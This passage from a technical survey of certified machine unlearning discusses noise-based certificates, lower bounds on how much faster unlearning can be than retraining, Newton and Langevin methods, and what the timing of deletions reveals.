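The proof compares two runs on the same retain set from different starting models. After the first stage, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. At each step, weight decay multiplies their distance by 1 − γλ, and the two gradients can add at most 2γC₁. The noise hides this distance gradually, and hiding a length a in one step uses a²/(2σ²) of a budget ρ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ρ is about 0.021, the same as for descent with noise at the end. The noisy steps can stop once they have hidden the whole distance.

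Dolgova and Stich, in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, calculated the least noise that this proof permits. If λC₀ is less than C₁, it is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\gamma\,(2-\gamma\lambda)}{\rho}\left(2-\frac{\lambda C_0}{C_1}\right)C_0C_1$$

and the number of steps at this noise level is

$$T = \frac{\ln(1-\lambda C_0/C_1)}{\ln(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

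With C₀ = 1, C₁ = 2, λ = 1 and γ = 0.01, this gives 69 steps and a σ of about 2.4. More noise allows fewer steps, and a single step is enough if σ is about 9.9. The operator can calculate T and σ from the privacy budget, the two clipping lengths and the training settings, without using the retain set, the forget set or the trained weights.

In each step of this example, the gradient moves the model by at most 0.02, while the noise moves it by about 240 if the model has 10,000 parameters. After 69 steps, weight decay has halved the old parameters, and the accumulated noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of about 15. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a combination of weight decay and noise as "iterative re-initialization", because each step mixes the current weights with random ones. Almost nothing of the old model remains in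 the example, so the ordinary training afterwards has to produce nearly all the accuracy.

Dolgova and Stich point out that the lower limit on the noise comes from this proof. A different analysis might certify the same method with less noise.

### The argument from random weights

Their broader argument does not depend on the amount of noise. It applies to any unlearning method with a fixed number of steps and a certificate that covers all starting models:

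1. On a given retain set, the method's outputs from any two starting models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.
2. The number of steps, T, is the same for every starting model.
3. Suppose that the method, starting from the trained model, usually reaches some target accuracy within T steps. Suppose also that T is much smaller than T_retrain, the fewest steps in which any procedure can reliably reach that accuracy from scratch.
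4. By the certificate, the same T steps starting from random weights must reach the target almost as often.
5. Running those steps from random weights is a way of retraining, and it takes far fewer than T_retrain steps. This contradicts the definition of T_retrain.

A method of this kind can therefore be accurate or much faster than retraining, but not both. The argument does not establish which one it will lack. If T is small, the method finishes quickly but is less accurate.

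"Almost as often" has an exact meaning. Let p be the probability that the method misses the target when it starts from the trained model, and p′ the probability when it starts from random weights. Then

$$p' \le e^{\varepsilon}\,p + \delta$$

The published version has 2δ, but one δ is enough because the set of models that miss the target is one of the sets S in the definition of indistinguishability. Suppose the method misses the target 1% of the time when it starts from the trained model. At ε = 1, it misses at most about 2.7% of the time when it starts from random weights. At ε = 3, the limit is about 20%. At ε = 5, it is 148%, which rules nothing out because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

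The certificate also works in the other direction, which gives a weaker result at larger ε. At ε = 5, a method that succeeds 99% of the time from the trained model must succeed at least 0.67% of the time from random weights. An operator could run the method from new random weights, test the result, and repeat until an attempt succeeds. This would take about 150 attempts on average, so unlearning could be at most about 150 times as fast as the best way to retrain, ignoring testing time. This extension is not in the paper, and its bound also weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 30, it rules out only speed-ups of more than about ten trillion times.

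Gunn's similar argument shows that the accuracy must come from computation during unlearning. It allows this computation to be short when the starting model is good and long when it is bad, unless the number of steps is fixed in advance.

### How far the premises hold

Noisy fine-tuning satisfies the requirements on the certificate and the number of steps. Its proof allows any starting model, because the first stage brings every model within a distance C₀ of zero. Dolgova and Stich note that the argument also works for total computation or clock time instead of steps, provided that the computation does not depend on the weights.

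Dolgova and Stich are more cautious about the comparison with retraining. The certificate shows that T steps from random weights succeed slightly less often than T steps from the trained model (97.3% of the time instead of 99% in the example with ε = 1). There is no contradiction if retraining can reach the target 97.3% of the time in far fewer steps than it needs for 99%, which may be the case. They therefore describe the argument as revealing a tension, not as a strict proof of impossibility.

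This objection matters less if the operator can test a model's accuracy and retrain again after a failure. A second attempt raises the success rate from 97.3% to more than 99.9%. Two attempts take 2T steps, so at ε = 1 unlearning can be at most about twice as fast as retraining that matches the original success rate. The objection is more serious at larger ε, where one attempt from random weights may rarely succeed.

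T_retrain is the fewest steps any procedure needs, and the operator's usual training algorithm may take more. Noisy fine-tuning could then be faster than that algorithm without contradiction. But the operator could run the same fine-tuning steps from random weights and reach nearly the same accuracy in the same time, so the speedup would come from a better training algorithm rather than from starting with the old model.

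The weights in the comparison can be random or any others that do not depend on the forget set, including those of a public model trained on other data. If a network gained most of its abilities from public data, retraining can also start from the weights learned from that data. Starting from the old model then gives unlearning an advantage only through what that model learned afterwards.

A method that is fast and accurate at small ε therefore cannot have both a guarantee that holds for all starting models and a running time fixed in advance.

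### A guarantee for the two models that matter

Dolgova and Stich use the same kind of reference as Sekhari and colleagues, so the certificate needs to cover only two starting models, the old one and the retrained one. If these two models are close together, less noise can hide the difference. The certificate implies nothing about a start from random weights.

Neel and colleagues' fixed budgets for strongly convex losses avoid the argument in this way, because a deletion moves the optimum only a limited distance. A guarantee can be even narrower and cover only one fixed training set and forget set. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes this from a uniform guarantee for all such sets. The narrower guarantee can account for a forget set that barely affected the model, but the operator then cannot promise everyone the same ε and running time before seeing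 their requests.

For a neural network, it is hard to prove that the old and retrained models are close. If M is the largest curvature of the loss, a gradient step with step size γ can multiply the distance between two models by as much as 1 + γM. With γM = 0.1, the bound grows by a factor of more than 10⁴¹ over 1,000 steps. Real training runs do not separate nearly this quickly, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

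*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) certifies unlearning for non-convex losses by returning to an earlier checkpoint from the original training and continuing training on the retain set. Repeating more of the training brings the result closer to a retrained model but saves less time, and going back to the start is full retraining.

Dolgova and Stich measure the distance instead. Before any deletion request arrives, they train ten pairs of models. The models in each pair have the same initial weights, random seeds and data order, but one trains on the full data and the other on data in which retained examples replace either a random 10% of the examples or an entire class. They then compute an estimate Δ from the ten distances between paired models at the end of training, for example by taking a high quantile. The operator calculates the noise with Δ/2 in place of C₀ and skips the initial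 shrinking.

The resulting certificate holds if the old and retrained models are within Δ of each other. Any probability that they are farther apart adds to δ, and ten pairs are too few to establish that this probability is small. Even if the operator sets Δ to the largest of the ten distances, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that a new pair's distance will exceed Δ at most 26% of the time. To lower this bound to 0.001%, the usual δ in the paper's experiments, the operator would need about 300,000 pairs.

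If the estimate proves too low, the operator does not have to repeat the unlearning. Dolgova and Stich show how to calculate a weaker guarantee for the same run. If the true distance is twice the estimate, an ε of 1 becomes about 2, and an ε of 50 becomes about 140 (both with δ = 0.00001). The operator still needs to know the true distance to calculate this guarantee.

The estimate also applies only to the kind of deletion the operator tested, and Dolgova and Stich advise measuring again if the deletions change substantially. An operator who tests only random deletions learns little about requests from an attacker who has planted examples to move the model as far as possible.

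### Noise in one block at a time

Every step of noisy fine-tuning also adds noise to every parameter, a problem that measuring the distance does not solve. Dolgova and Stich tested the standard method on ViT-Tiny, a small image-recognition network, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When unlearning began, test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing, and it did not recover during 300 further steps of ordinary training.

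The *block-wise* version divides the parameters into k blocks. The operator takes T noisy steps in each block in turn, keeping the others fixed, and then trains the whole network without noise. The noise on each parameter has the same standard deviation as before, but the total length of the noise vector in each step is smaller by a factor of √k. The proof divides the privacy budget among the blocks, so the overall guarantee stays the same. The total number of noisy steps, kT, is still fixed in advance, so with the original clipping to length C₀, the argument from random weights would apply to this version too.

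In an experiment that deleted all the 5s from MNIST, with ε = 75 and the same measured distance for both methods, the standard version ended with a test accuracy of 14% and the block-wise version with 88%, compared with 89% for full retraining. Measuring the distance was therefore not enough to prevent the collapse. The argument from random weights cannot explain the collapse either, because its inequality gives no useful bound at this ε. The amount of noise in each step is a better explanation.

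On ViT-Tiny, with ε = 50, two blocks and a random 10% of the data to forget, accuracy fell to 38% during the noisy steps and then recovered to almost 90%. The noisy steps took about 1.5 seconds, and almost all of the procedure's 91 seconds went into ordinary training. With 32 blocks, the noisy steps took 25 seconds and the final accuracy was about the same.

This recovery does not show how much the old model helped. The network was pretrained on public images before it was trained on CIFAR-10. After the noisy steps, it needed at most about one and a half passes over the retain set, while the retraining baseline started from the same public model and made 50. A fair test of the old model's value would also train the public model for one and a half passes.

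### What the timing leaves out

In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Dolgova and Stich deleted one class and compared the block-wise method with full retraining:

| | Full retraining | Block-wise method |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 46.37 minutes | 0.85 minutes |
| Test accuracy | 86.14% | 83.37% |
| Accuracy on the retain set | 100% | 96.18% |

The block-wise method was about 55 times as fast as retraining, but its test accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower. Repeating the experiment for each of the ten classes gave an average gap of 1.5 points. Retraining might reach the lower accuracy well before 46 minutes, so the ratio at equal accuracy is probably smaller than 55.

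The 0.85 minutes also exclude the time spent measuring the distance. Ten pairs require 20 training runs, which would take more than 15 hours if each takes as long as retraining. Each later deletion saves about 45 minutes, so the operator needs about 20 deletions to make up that time, and a new kind of deletion would require new measurements. This may be worthwhile for a service with frequent, similar requests, but an operator who expects only a few requests would do better to retrain each time.

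The certificates in these experiments are also very weak. Most of the tests on MNIST and ViT-Tiny used an ε between 30 and 90. Even an ε of 30 allows the unlearned model to have some property ten trillion times as often as the reference. For class deletion with ResNet-18, another standard image network, the paper lists ε = 165,000, which allows a factor with more than 70,000 digits. The measured distance Δ helps explain the difference. Dolgova and Stich used a Δ of 50 for ResNet-18, which was trained from scratch, and at most 0.5 for ViT-Tiny, where both models in a pair started from the same public weights.

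A method with a weak certificate may still forget well. Dolgova and Stich tested whether an attacker could recognise the deleted images as training data, and the attacker identified none. But three methods without certificates passed the same test.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, ran a more direct test of a version of noisy fine-tuning that also limits the length of the parameter vector during the noisy phase. They set aside six batches of 750 images. In each of 100 runs, they trained the model on the retain set and three randomly chosen batches, then unlearned those three. An auditor given the unlearned model had to infer which batches it had forgotten. The test found no sign of leakage, even with a certified ε of 100,000. A separate audit of fine-tuning on the retain set without noise ruled out every ε below about 80, for δ = 0.

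The audit of the noisy method could not have detected a very large ε. There are only 20 ways to choose three batches from six, and by the paper's formula, an auditor who guessed correctly in all 100 runs could have shown only that ε was above about 3. A method that destroys the old model with noise and then trains again would also pass. The audit is therefore good evidence that the method forgets, but not that it has an advantage over retraining.

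### Letting the weights determine the running time

An operator can instead keep the guarantee for all starting models and let the running time vary. Suppose a method stops after 1,000 steps when it starts from the trained model and after 100,000 when it starts from random weights. Its outputs can be indistinguishable in the two cases even though retraining takes 100 times as many steps. Gradient descent on a strongly convex loss can work like this, because the operator can stop once the gradient is small enough.

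If the number of steps is not fixed in advance, the operator can no longer guarantee that every request will take much less time than retraining, and slow-down attacks become possible. The operator also needs a reliable rule for when to stop, and the size of the gradient is not a reliable guide for neural networks.

The number of steps must also vary before the noise makes the models nearly indistinguishable. If an operator takes a fixed number of noisy steps and then trains without noise until the model is accurate enough, the certificate guarantees that, by the end of the noisy steps, the model is nearly indistinguishable from one that started from random weights. The remaining training time depends only on that noisy model, the retain set and new random choices, so the same inequality applies to it. If ε = 1 and only 1% of runs from the trained model need more than 1,000 further steps,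 then at most about 2.7% of runs from random weights do.

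## How much faster than retraining any method can be

The running times so far belong to particular methods, and someone could invent a faster one. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* left open whether unlearning time has any lower limit. In *When to Forget?*, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) asked how fast the best possible method can be. They studied the *unlearning complexity ratio*, the time unlearning takes divided by the time full retraining takes to reach the same excess risk.

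### The best algorithm on the hardest loss

Both times in the ratio are *minimax* times. For each algorithm, one finds the loss on which it takes longest, and then one picks the algorithm whose longest time is shortest:

$$T_S=\min_{A}\,\max_{\ell}\,T_\alpha(A,\ell),\qquad T_U=\min_{U}\,\max_{\ell}\,T_\alpha(U,\ell)$$

Here T_α is the number of gradient computations needed to bring the expected excess risk on the retained data down to α. The first minimum is over all retraining algorithms A, and the second is over all unlearning algorithms U with an (ε, δ) guarantee. If T_U/T_S is 0.01, some unlearning method handles every permitted loss in 1% of the time that retraining needs for its hardest loss. If the ratio is near 1, every unlearning method is slow on some loss but may still be fast on the operator's loss.

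The permitted losses are strongly convex, with curvature of at least m, and no example has a gradient longer than L. At each step, the algorithm receives the gradient of one random retained example. It may remember earlier steps and add noise. Retraining starts with all parameters at zero, while unlearning starts at the exact optimum for the full data. The unlearning algorithm cannot use the forget set.

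The assumption that unlearning starts from the exact optimum works in its favour, since real training only comes close to that point. It also limits the results to a single batch of deletions, because a noisy unlearned model is no longer at the optimum when the next request arrives.

At the all-zero starting point, the excess risk is at most α₀ = L²/(8m). To reach a target excess risk α below α₀, retraining takes time of order α₀/α, and no algorithm improves on that order. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, needs at most 16α₀/α steps. This bound does not depend on the number of examples, because a random sample is enough to estimate the average gradient.

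Retraining with stochastic gradient descent is much faster than retraining with full gradients. In the earlier example with L = 1, m = 0.1 and α = 0.01, full-gradient retraining without noise took 22 million gradient computations, while stochastic gradient descent needs at most 2,000. Unlearning 100 examples by full-gradient descent took 5 million, so it saves time only for an operator who would otherwise retrain with full gradients.

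### Three regimes

Let f be the forgotten fraction of the data, and let

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Gaussian noise with standard deviation κΔ on each parameter hides a distance of Δ between two models. With δ = 0.00001, κ is about 4.8 at ε = 1. For small f and up to constants, Van Waerebeke and colleagues proved the following:

| Target excess risk α | What is possible | Ratio T_U/T_S |
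|---|---|---|
| Above f(f + √d κ)α₀ | Noise alone is enough | 0 |
| Above f²(1 + dκ²)α₀ | Noise followed by fine-tuning beats retraining | At most of order f²(1 + dκ²)α₀/α |
| Below f²(1 + κ²)α₀ | No method beats retraining by more than a constant factor | At least a constant |

The first result follows from the distance between optima, which is at most about fL/m. Noise of κfL/m on each parameter hides this distance, and the total length of the noise is about √d κfL/m. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the noise raises it by at most √d κfL²/m. But L²/m equals 8α₀, so the published proof supports a threshold eight times as high as the one in the theorem.

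For lower targets, the operator adds the same noise and then runs stochastic gradient descent on the retain set. After the noise, the average squared distance to the new optimum is at most (1 + dκ²)(fL/m)². From a distance R, the standard guarantee for convex losses limits the expected excess risk after T steps to LR/√T. Setting this equal to α gives

$$T = 64\,f^2\,(1+d\kappa^2)\left(\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

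Dividing by the retraining time gives the ratio in the table. Since the ratio depends on f², forgetting half as much data takes a quarter of the time.

Although the loss is strongly convex, the proof uses the slower guarantee for convex losses because it improves when the starting point is closer to the minimizer. This is enough for unlearning to beat retraining when the target is loose. The faster guarantee for strongly convex losses, 2L²/(mT), does not depend on the starting point, because the randomness of single-example gradients soon matters more than the initial distance.

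### Two problems with the same old model

The lower bound uses losses for which the old model is useless. Give each example a value g of 1 or −1, and let its loss be

$$\frac{m}{2}\|\theta\|^2-\frac{L}{2}\,g\,\theta_1$$

At the optimum, the first parameter is L/(2m) times the average of g and every other parameter is zero, so finding the optimum amounts to finding that average.

The proof compares two such problems:

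1. In problem A, the retained values average γ. In problem B, they average −γ.
2. In each problem, the forgotten values cancel the retained ones, so the full-data average is zero. The old model is then the same in both and gives no clue about which problem the operator faces.
3. The two retain-set optima are Lγ/m apart. A model halfway between them has an excess risk of α₀γ² in both problems, and moving closer to one optimum makes the model worse for the other.
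4. To do better, the algorithm must find out whether positive or negative values are more common in the retain set. This is like telling a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + γ)/2 from one with probability (1 − γ)/2, which takes about 1/γ² tosses.

Reaching a target risk α somewhat below α₀γ² therefore takes about 1/γ² gradients, which is of order α₀/α, the same as retraining. The forget set can cancel the retained values only if γ is at most about f, so this argument covers targets below about f²α₀. So for any fixed f and ε, unlearning is faster than retraining by at most a constant factor once the target is strict enough.

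The argument so far uses only accuracy. The certificate extends it to larger γ, where the old model does contain some information about the retain set. Suppose the retained values average γ. The full-data average is then about γ − f if all the forgotten values are −1, and about γ + f if they are all 1. A certified algorithm must return nearly the same distribution of models in both cases, because the retain set is the same. But a retain set averaging γ + 2f, combined with forgotten values of −1, also gives a full-data average of about γ + f. The algorithm then starts from the same model as in the second case, and a short run cannot distinguish the two retain sets. Repeating these two steps connects −γ to γ in about γ/f rounds.

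The certificate limits the change in any event's probability to e^ε − 1 + δ per round. At ε = 0.01 this is about 0.01, so the total change after 50 rounds is at most about a half. The argument then works for γ up to about 50f, which raises the threshold for α roughly 2,500-fold. At ε = 1 the limit for one round is about 1.7, and the certificate adds nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1 anyway.

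The constant factor in the theorem also leaves room for unlearning to be much faster than retraining. The published proof shows that unlearning takes at least 0.0038α₀/α gradient computations, while 16α₀/α suffice for retraining, so it rules out only speed-ups of more than about 4,000 times. With a better choice of γ, the same argument rules out speed-ups of more than about 270 times for targets below f²α₀/3.

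### Why accuracy creates a lower limit

Padding a procedure with useless steps leaves its accuracy unchanged, so even indistinguishability and accuracy together put no upper limit on running time.

Indistinguishability alone sets no lower limit on running time, since returning a fixed model takes no time. But a fixed model cannot be accurate for both problem A and problem B, so an accurate procedure has to learn something about the retain set. If the old model does not contain that information, or the certificate prevents the procedure from using it, the procedure must compute gradients. The fixed-step argument in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* also combines a certificate with accuracy to limit the possible speed-up.

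### What an operator with more information can do

The lower bound no longer holds if the algorithm may use the forget set. In problems A and B, the operator could subtract the forgotten values from the full-data average and obtain the retained average exactly. This takes k gradient computations for k deletions, however strict the target is. Van Waerebeke and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may be faster and leave lower bounds for them as an open problem. They also note that most exact methods fall outside their framework because they change the original training.

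It also matters that examples are chosen at random. An operator who reads a finite retain set in order can compute its average in one pass, so retraining never needs more than one pass for this family of losses, whereas the formula α₀/α grows without limit as the target becomes stricter. The lower bounds are most informative for targets of about α₀/n or higher, where random sampling takes about one pass or less.

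*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) gives a lower bound for a regression problem in which the procedure has the old model, the forget set and a sample of the retain set. If the true parameters for the forgotten and retained data are up to D apart, a sample of N retained examples leaves an additional error in the parameters of order

$$f D\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

With f = 0.01, D = 1 and 100 parameters, reducing this error to 0.001 takes about 10,000 retained examples, ignoring constants. The bound applies to the number of examples, not to running time, but reading 10,000 examples takes at least 10,000 operations. The exact least-squares update avoids the bound because its stored matrix summarises the whole retain set.

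### One deletion from a million examples

Suppose an operator deletes one example from a million, so f = 0.000001. Take α₀ = 1 and a target of α = 1/n = 0.000001, since Van Waerebeke and colleagues note that the error from having only n training examples is often of this order. The bound on the ratio is then about dκ²/n:

| Parameters | ε | Bound on the ratio, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 0.001 |
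| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 million | 4.8 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 | 230 |

The first row uses κ = 1, a weak guarantee that allows a factor of more than 120. A guarantee with ε = 1 raises the ratio to about 0.02. With the constants included, unlearning takes at most about 64,000 gradient computations in the first row and 1.5 million in the second, compared with at most 16 million for retraining. The ratios of these upper bounds are about 0.004 and 0.09.

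The speedup disappears quickly as the forget set grows. At κ = 1, unlearning k examples is faster than retraining only up to about k = √(n/d), which is 32 examples out of a million when d = 1,000. At ε = 1, the limit is about six examples.

With ten million parameters, the upper bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees no saving over retraining. The lower bound doesn't rule out a saving either, because at κ = 1 its threshold is a constant times 2 × 10⁻¹², far below the target of 10⁻⁶. The method's time grows with dκ², whereas the lower bound contains only κ², and Van Waerebeke and colleagues do not close this gap. Their results therefore don't determine whether fast unlearning is possible for very large models.

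Many losses also have an upper limit M on their curvature, and then noise alone can achieve much more. The following short calculation is not in the paper. With such a limit, the loss near the optimum rises with the square of the distance, so noise alone gives an expected excess risk of at most

$$4\,\frac{M}{m}\,f^2\,(1+d\kappa^2)\,\alpha_0$$

With M = 10m, 1,000 parameters and κ = 1, this is 0.00000004, well below the target, so the operator can delete the example without computing any gradients. At ε = 1, the result is 0.0000009, which just meets the target.

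The same formula applies to the earlier example in which full-gradient descent needed 5 million gradient computations to unlearn 100 examples. If the old model is at the optimum, adding noise alone gives an excess risk of about 0.001, below the target of 0.01.

The lower bound still holds for these smoother losses, because the losses in its proof have the same curvature in every direction. With only one parameter and M = m, there is almost no middle regime, because noise alone works for targets above a constant times f²(1 + κ²)α₀, and no method saves more than a constant factor for targets below a smaller constant times the same expression.

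### Measuring the ratio

Van Waerebeke and colleagues tested the theory by forgetting 1% of the data in two ways. They compared retraining by stochastic gradient descent with adding noise and then fine-tuning. They varied α and κ over several orders of magnitude and averaged 50 runs for each setting. One experiment used a synthetic loss based on the one in the lower-bound proof, and the other used a classifier for small images of handwritten digits.

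All three regimes appeared in both experiments. Unlearning took no time at loose targets with little noise, and its advantage shrank as the target or the certificate became stricter. The ratio was well below 1 across a large part of each plot. The lowest α at which noise alone worked grew with the square of κ for the digits, as predicted for losses with limited curvature, and in proportion to κ for the synthetic loss.

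The measured ratios compare two particular algorithms, so a better unlearning method could achieve lower ratios. But the digits experiment also favored unlearning by scaling the noise to the true distance between the old and new optima, which an operator can know exactly only by finding the new optimum. An operator who had to use the general bound fL/m would add more noise and need more fine-tuning.

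### Savings for noisy gradient methods

An earlier way to prove that unlearning is faster than retraining was to compare how far each starts from the distribution of models that both approach. In *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the operator trains the original model with noise added at every step until the distribution of models stops changing. After a deletion, the operator continues the same noisy steps on the updated data, which moves the distribution towards the one that retraining would reach.

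For strongly convex losses and n training examples, the Rényi divergence between the old and new distributions is at most of order 1/n². A fixed starting distribution for retraining can have a divergence of order 1 from the new distribution. Each noisy step reduces the divergence by at least a fixed fraction, so the number of steps saved by starting from the old distribution grows with the logarithm of n². If each step reduces the divergence by 1%, this saves about 2,750 steps for a million examples. Regehr and colleagues likewise describe the saving from starting descent at the old model as only logarithmic.

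The logistic regression experiments used two classes of MNIST digits and image features from CIFAR-10. One noisy step was enough to unlearn one example, with accuracy similar to that of retraining. Unlearning 100 examples at ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, depending on the noise. The comparison with retraining is less informative because Chien and colleagues started retraining from parameters around 1,000, far from the optimum, and ran it for a fixed 10,000 steps to make sure that it converged. Retraining would have taken fewer steps if it had started closer to the optimum or stopped once it matched the unlearned model's accuracy.

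*Langevin Unlearning* also has a certificate for non-convex losses, but its bound on the number of steps is useless in practice. One constant in the bound contains the exponential of about 2R²/(ησ²), where R is the radius of the permitted region, η the step size and σ the noise level. With R = 1, η = 0.01 and σ = 0.03, the exponent is more than 200,000. The experiments therefore used only strongly convex losses.

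*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, extends the approach to small batches of examples. It bounds the distance between the old and retrained models by a quantity of order ηL/b, where b is the batch size. Retraining may have to cover the whole width of the permitted region. With a million examples, batches of 1,000, η = 0.01, L = 1 and m = 0.1, the bound is about 0.00003. If the region is 10 wide, starting from the old model saves about 13 passes over the data. The paper also reports using only 2% to 10% of the gradient computations of earlier unlearning methods, but this is not a comparison with retraining.

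An unlearning method that uses stochastic gradients can be certified without adding noise at every step. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) proves such a certificate for a stochastic version of Neel and colleagues' method on strongly convex losses.

### Newton steps

Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others. Newton's method uses the second derivatives to correct for this. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* gives an unlearning method for linear models, including logistic regression. It takes several Newton steps on the retain set and then adds noise. It shortens the steps when the gradient is large, so it converges even if the old model is far from the new optimum.

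The time depends on how much the gradients of the forgotten and retained data differ. Let π be the length of the average gradient on the forget set at the old model, including the gradient of the penalty on large parameters, and let μ be the strength of that penalty. The distance between the old and new optima is at most about D = fπ/μ. If the model predicts the forgotten examples well, π is usually small and the new optimum is close to the old one. This bound is tighter than the earlier one, which assumed that every forgotten example had the largest possible gradient, L.

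For logistic regression, the proof shows that the number of Newton steps needed to get within r of the new optimum is at most about

$$2D + 2\ln\frac{D}{r}$$

The published theorem has a square root of D in the first term, but the proof gives D. With D = 0.1 and r = 0.0007, the proof's bound is ten steps. Starting from scratch with D = 10, the bound is 39 steps, so by this bound starting from the old model is about four times as fast. The paper proves only upper bounds and does not compare unlearning with retraining.

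This method adds noise only at the end, not at the start like the previous one, so its step count grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the descent has to get about 9.9√d times closer to the optimum than accuracy alone would require. With ten million parameters, that is a factor of about 31,000, which takes about 21 extra Newton steps by the bound above. Gradient descent with M = 10m would need about 52 extra passes. Stochastic retraining takes at most 16 passes in the million-example case, so logarithmic growth does not guarantee a saving.

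The paper counts passes over the retain set, but a Newton pass takes much longer than a gradient pass. For a linear model with d parameters, computing the second derivatives takes about d times as many operations as computing the gradient. With 100 parameters, ten Newton steps take as long as about 1,000 gradient passes. Gradient descent covers the same distance in 25 passes at M = 10m, so Newton's method is faster only when the curvature is much more uneven. At M = 1,000m, for example, gradient descent would need about 2,500 passes. The paper's bound for gradient descent is also higher than necessary, because it uses the curvature of a sum, although the loss is an average.

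A single Newton step can be much faster if the operator has stored the second derivatives and may use the forget set, as in Sekhari and colleagues' method. Regehr and colleagues improved the analysis of its accuracy. Up to constants, the excess risk on new data is

$$\frac1n+\left(\frac kn\right)^2+\frac{d\,k^4\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^4}$$

The first two terms are the same as for retraining, and the third comes from the noise. With a million examples, 1,000 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the third term is smaller than the second for up to about 9,300 deletions.

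The time saved depends on the number of parameters. Inverting the stored matrix takes about d³ operations for a model with d parameters, and one pass of stochastic gradient descent over n examples takes about nd. With 1,000 parameters and a million examples, each takes about a billion operations. With 100 parameters, the inversion takes about a million operations and the pass about 100 million, so deleting one example takes about 1% as many operations as a pass. This does not contradict the lower bound by Van Waerebeke and colleagues, which applies to algorithms that have neither the forget set nor the stored matrix.

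These guarantees do not carry over to large networks. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* notes that losses rarely satisfy both the usual lower and upper limits on curvature when there are about as many parameters as training examples. *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* found that Newton unlearning works poorly on trained networks, including language models, because their second-derivative matrices are degenerate. The loss has almost no curvature in some directions, and Newton's method divides by the curvature, so its steps in those directions can be enormous. The paper proposes a cubic penalty that discourages long steps.

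## When the observer can see the clock

The guarantees so far assume an observer who sees only the published model. But people who know about a deletion request can often see when the new model appears. If the running time depends on the data, the delay can reveal information that the model does not.

Computation can therefore enter a definition of unlearning in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

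| Change to the definition | What it restricts | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the procedure's running time | How long unlearning may take | Excludes slow procedures |
| Limit the observer's computing power | Which observers the guarantee covers | None required |
| Count the running time as part of the output | What the time may reveal | Often slows the procedure down |

The combined definition given earlier, with its time fraction τ, limits the procedure.

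### An observer with limited computing power

Standard differential privacy holds against observers with unlimited computing power. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, in *Computational Differential Privacy*, ask for protection only against feasible ones. An observer is feasible if its computation grows at most polynomially with κ, a number that sets how hard the system is to break. One of their definitions requires, for every feasible observer A and any two data sets that differ in one record,

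$$\Pr[A(f(D_1)) = 1] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(f(D_2)) = 1] + \mathrm{negl}(\kappa)$$

Here f is the private algorithm, A returns 1 or 0 as its guess, and negl(κ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in κ. Another of their definitions requires that, to every feasible observer, the output of f looks like the output of some algorithm that is differentially private in the standard sense. That second algorithm only has to exist, so it may be too slow to run in practice.

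Computers usually generate random noise by stretching a short random seed into a long sequence. A 256-bit seed allows at most 2²⁵⁶ sequences, so an observer with unlimited computing power could try them all and find the one the operator used. No observer with feasible computing power can do this if the generator is sound.

The main gain Mironov and colleagues demonstrate is accuracy. Two parties each hold a list of bits and want to estimate how many positions differ between the lists. With computational privacy, the error of the estimate does not depend on the length of the lists.

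A weaker observer lets more procedures qualify, and some may be faster. But the definition does not require speed, because adding useless steps to a procedure does not change its output.

### Deletion that leaves no trace

In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) apply ideas from cryptography to everything an organisation does with personal data. They compare a real world, in which a person gives data to the organisation and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, in which the person never contacts the organisation. After the deletion, the organisation's memory and its communication with everyone else must have nearly the same joint distribution in both worlds. One version of the definition allows the observer comparing the worlds unlimited computing power, and a weaker version allows only a feasible amount.

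This is stricter than comparing models. The organisation must not keep a record of a deletion, or store files in a way that leaves a gap revealing it. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the definition mixes deletion with privacy, because it requires that no outsider be able to tell that the data ever existed. They propose an alternative without this requirement.

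Garg and colleagues do limit the organisation's running time, requiring its program to finish within nᶜ steps for an input of n bits, where c is some constant. If training takes n² steps, retraining also takes about n² steps, so it stays within the limit. The limit excludes infeasible computations but allows retraining, which is feasible but slow.

Their observer also cannot time a deletion, because only one program runs at a time in their model while the others are paused. They leave to future work any attacks that use scheduling and similar information. According to *Are Your Keys Protected?* by Ben Dov, David and colleagues, none of the accepted security definitions in cryptography accounts for what running time reveals.

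### What a slow deletion reveals

With Guo and colleagues' method, an ordinary deletion from the LSUN photographs took about half a second, but one that exhausted the error budget triggered a two-minute retraining. The certificate covers the published model in both cases, but anyone who sees the delay can conclude that the operator retrained. Since unusual examples use more of the budget, the delay is also evidence that the deleted example was unusual.

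Suppose that 1% of examples are unusual, and that deleting an unusual example triggers retraining half the time, compared with 1% of the time for other examples. After a slow deletion, the probability that the deleted example was unusual rises from 1% to 34%. With Guo and colleagues' method, the evidence is weaker if earlier deletions have used most of the budget. An observer who has counted the requests since the last retraining can allow for this.

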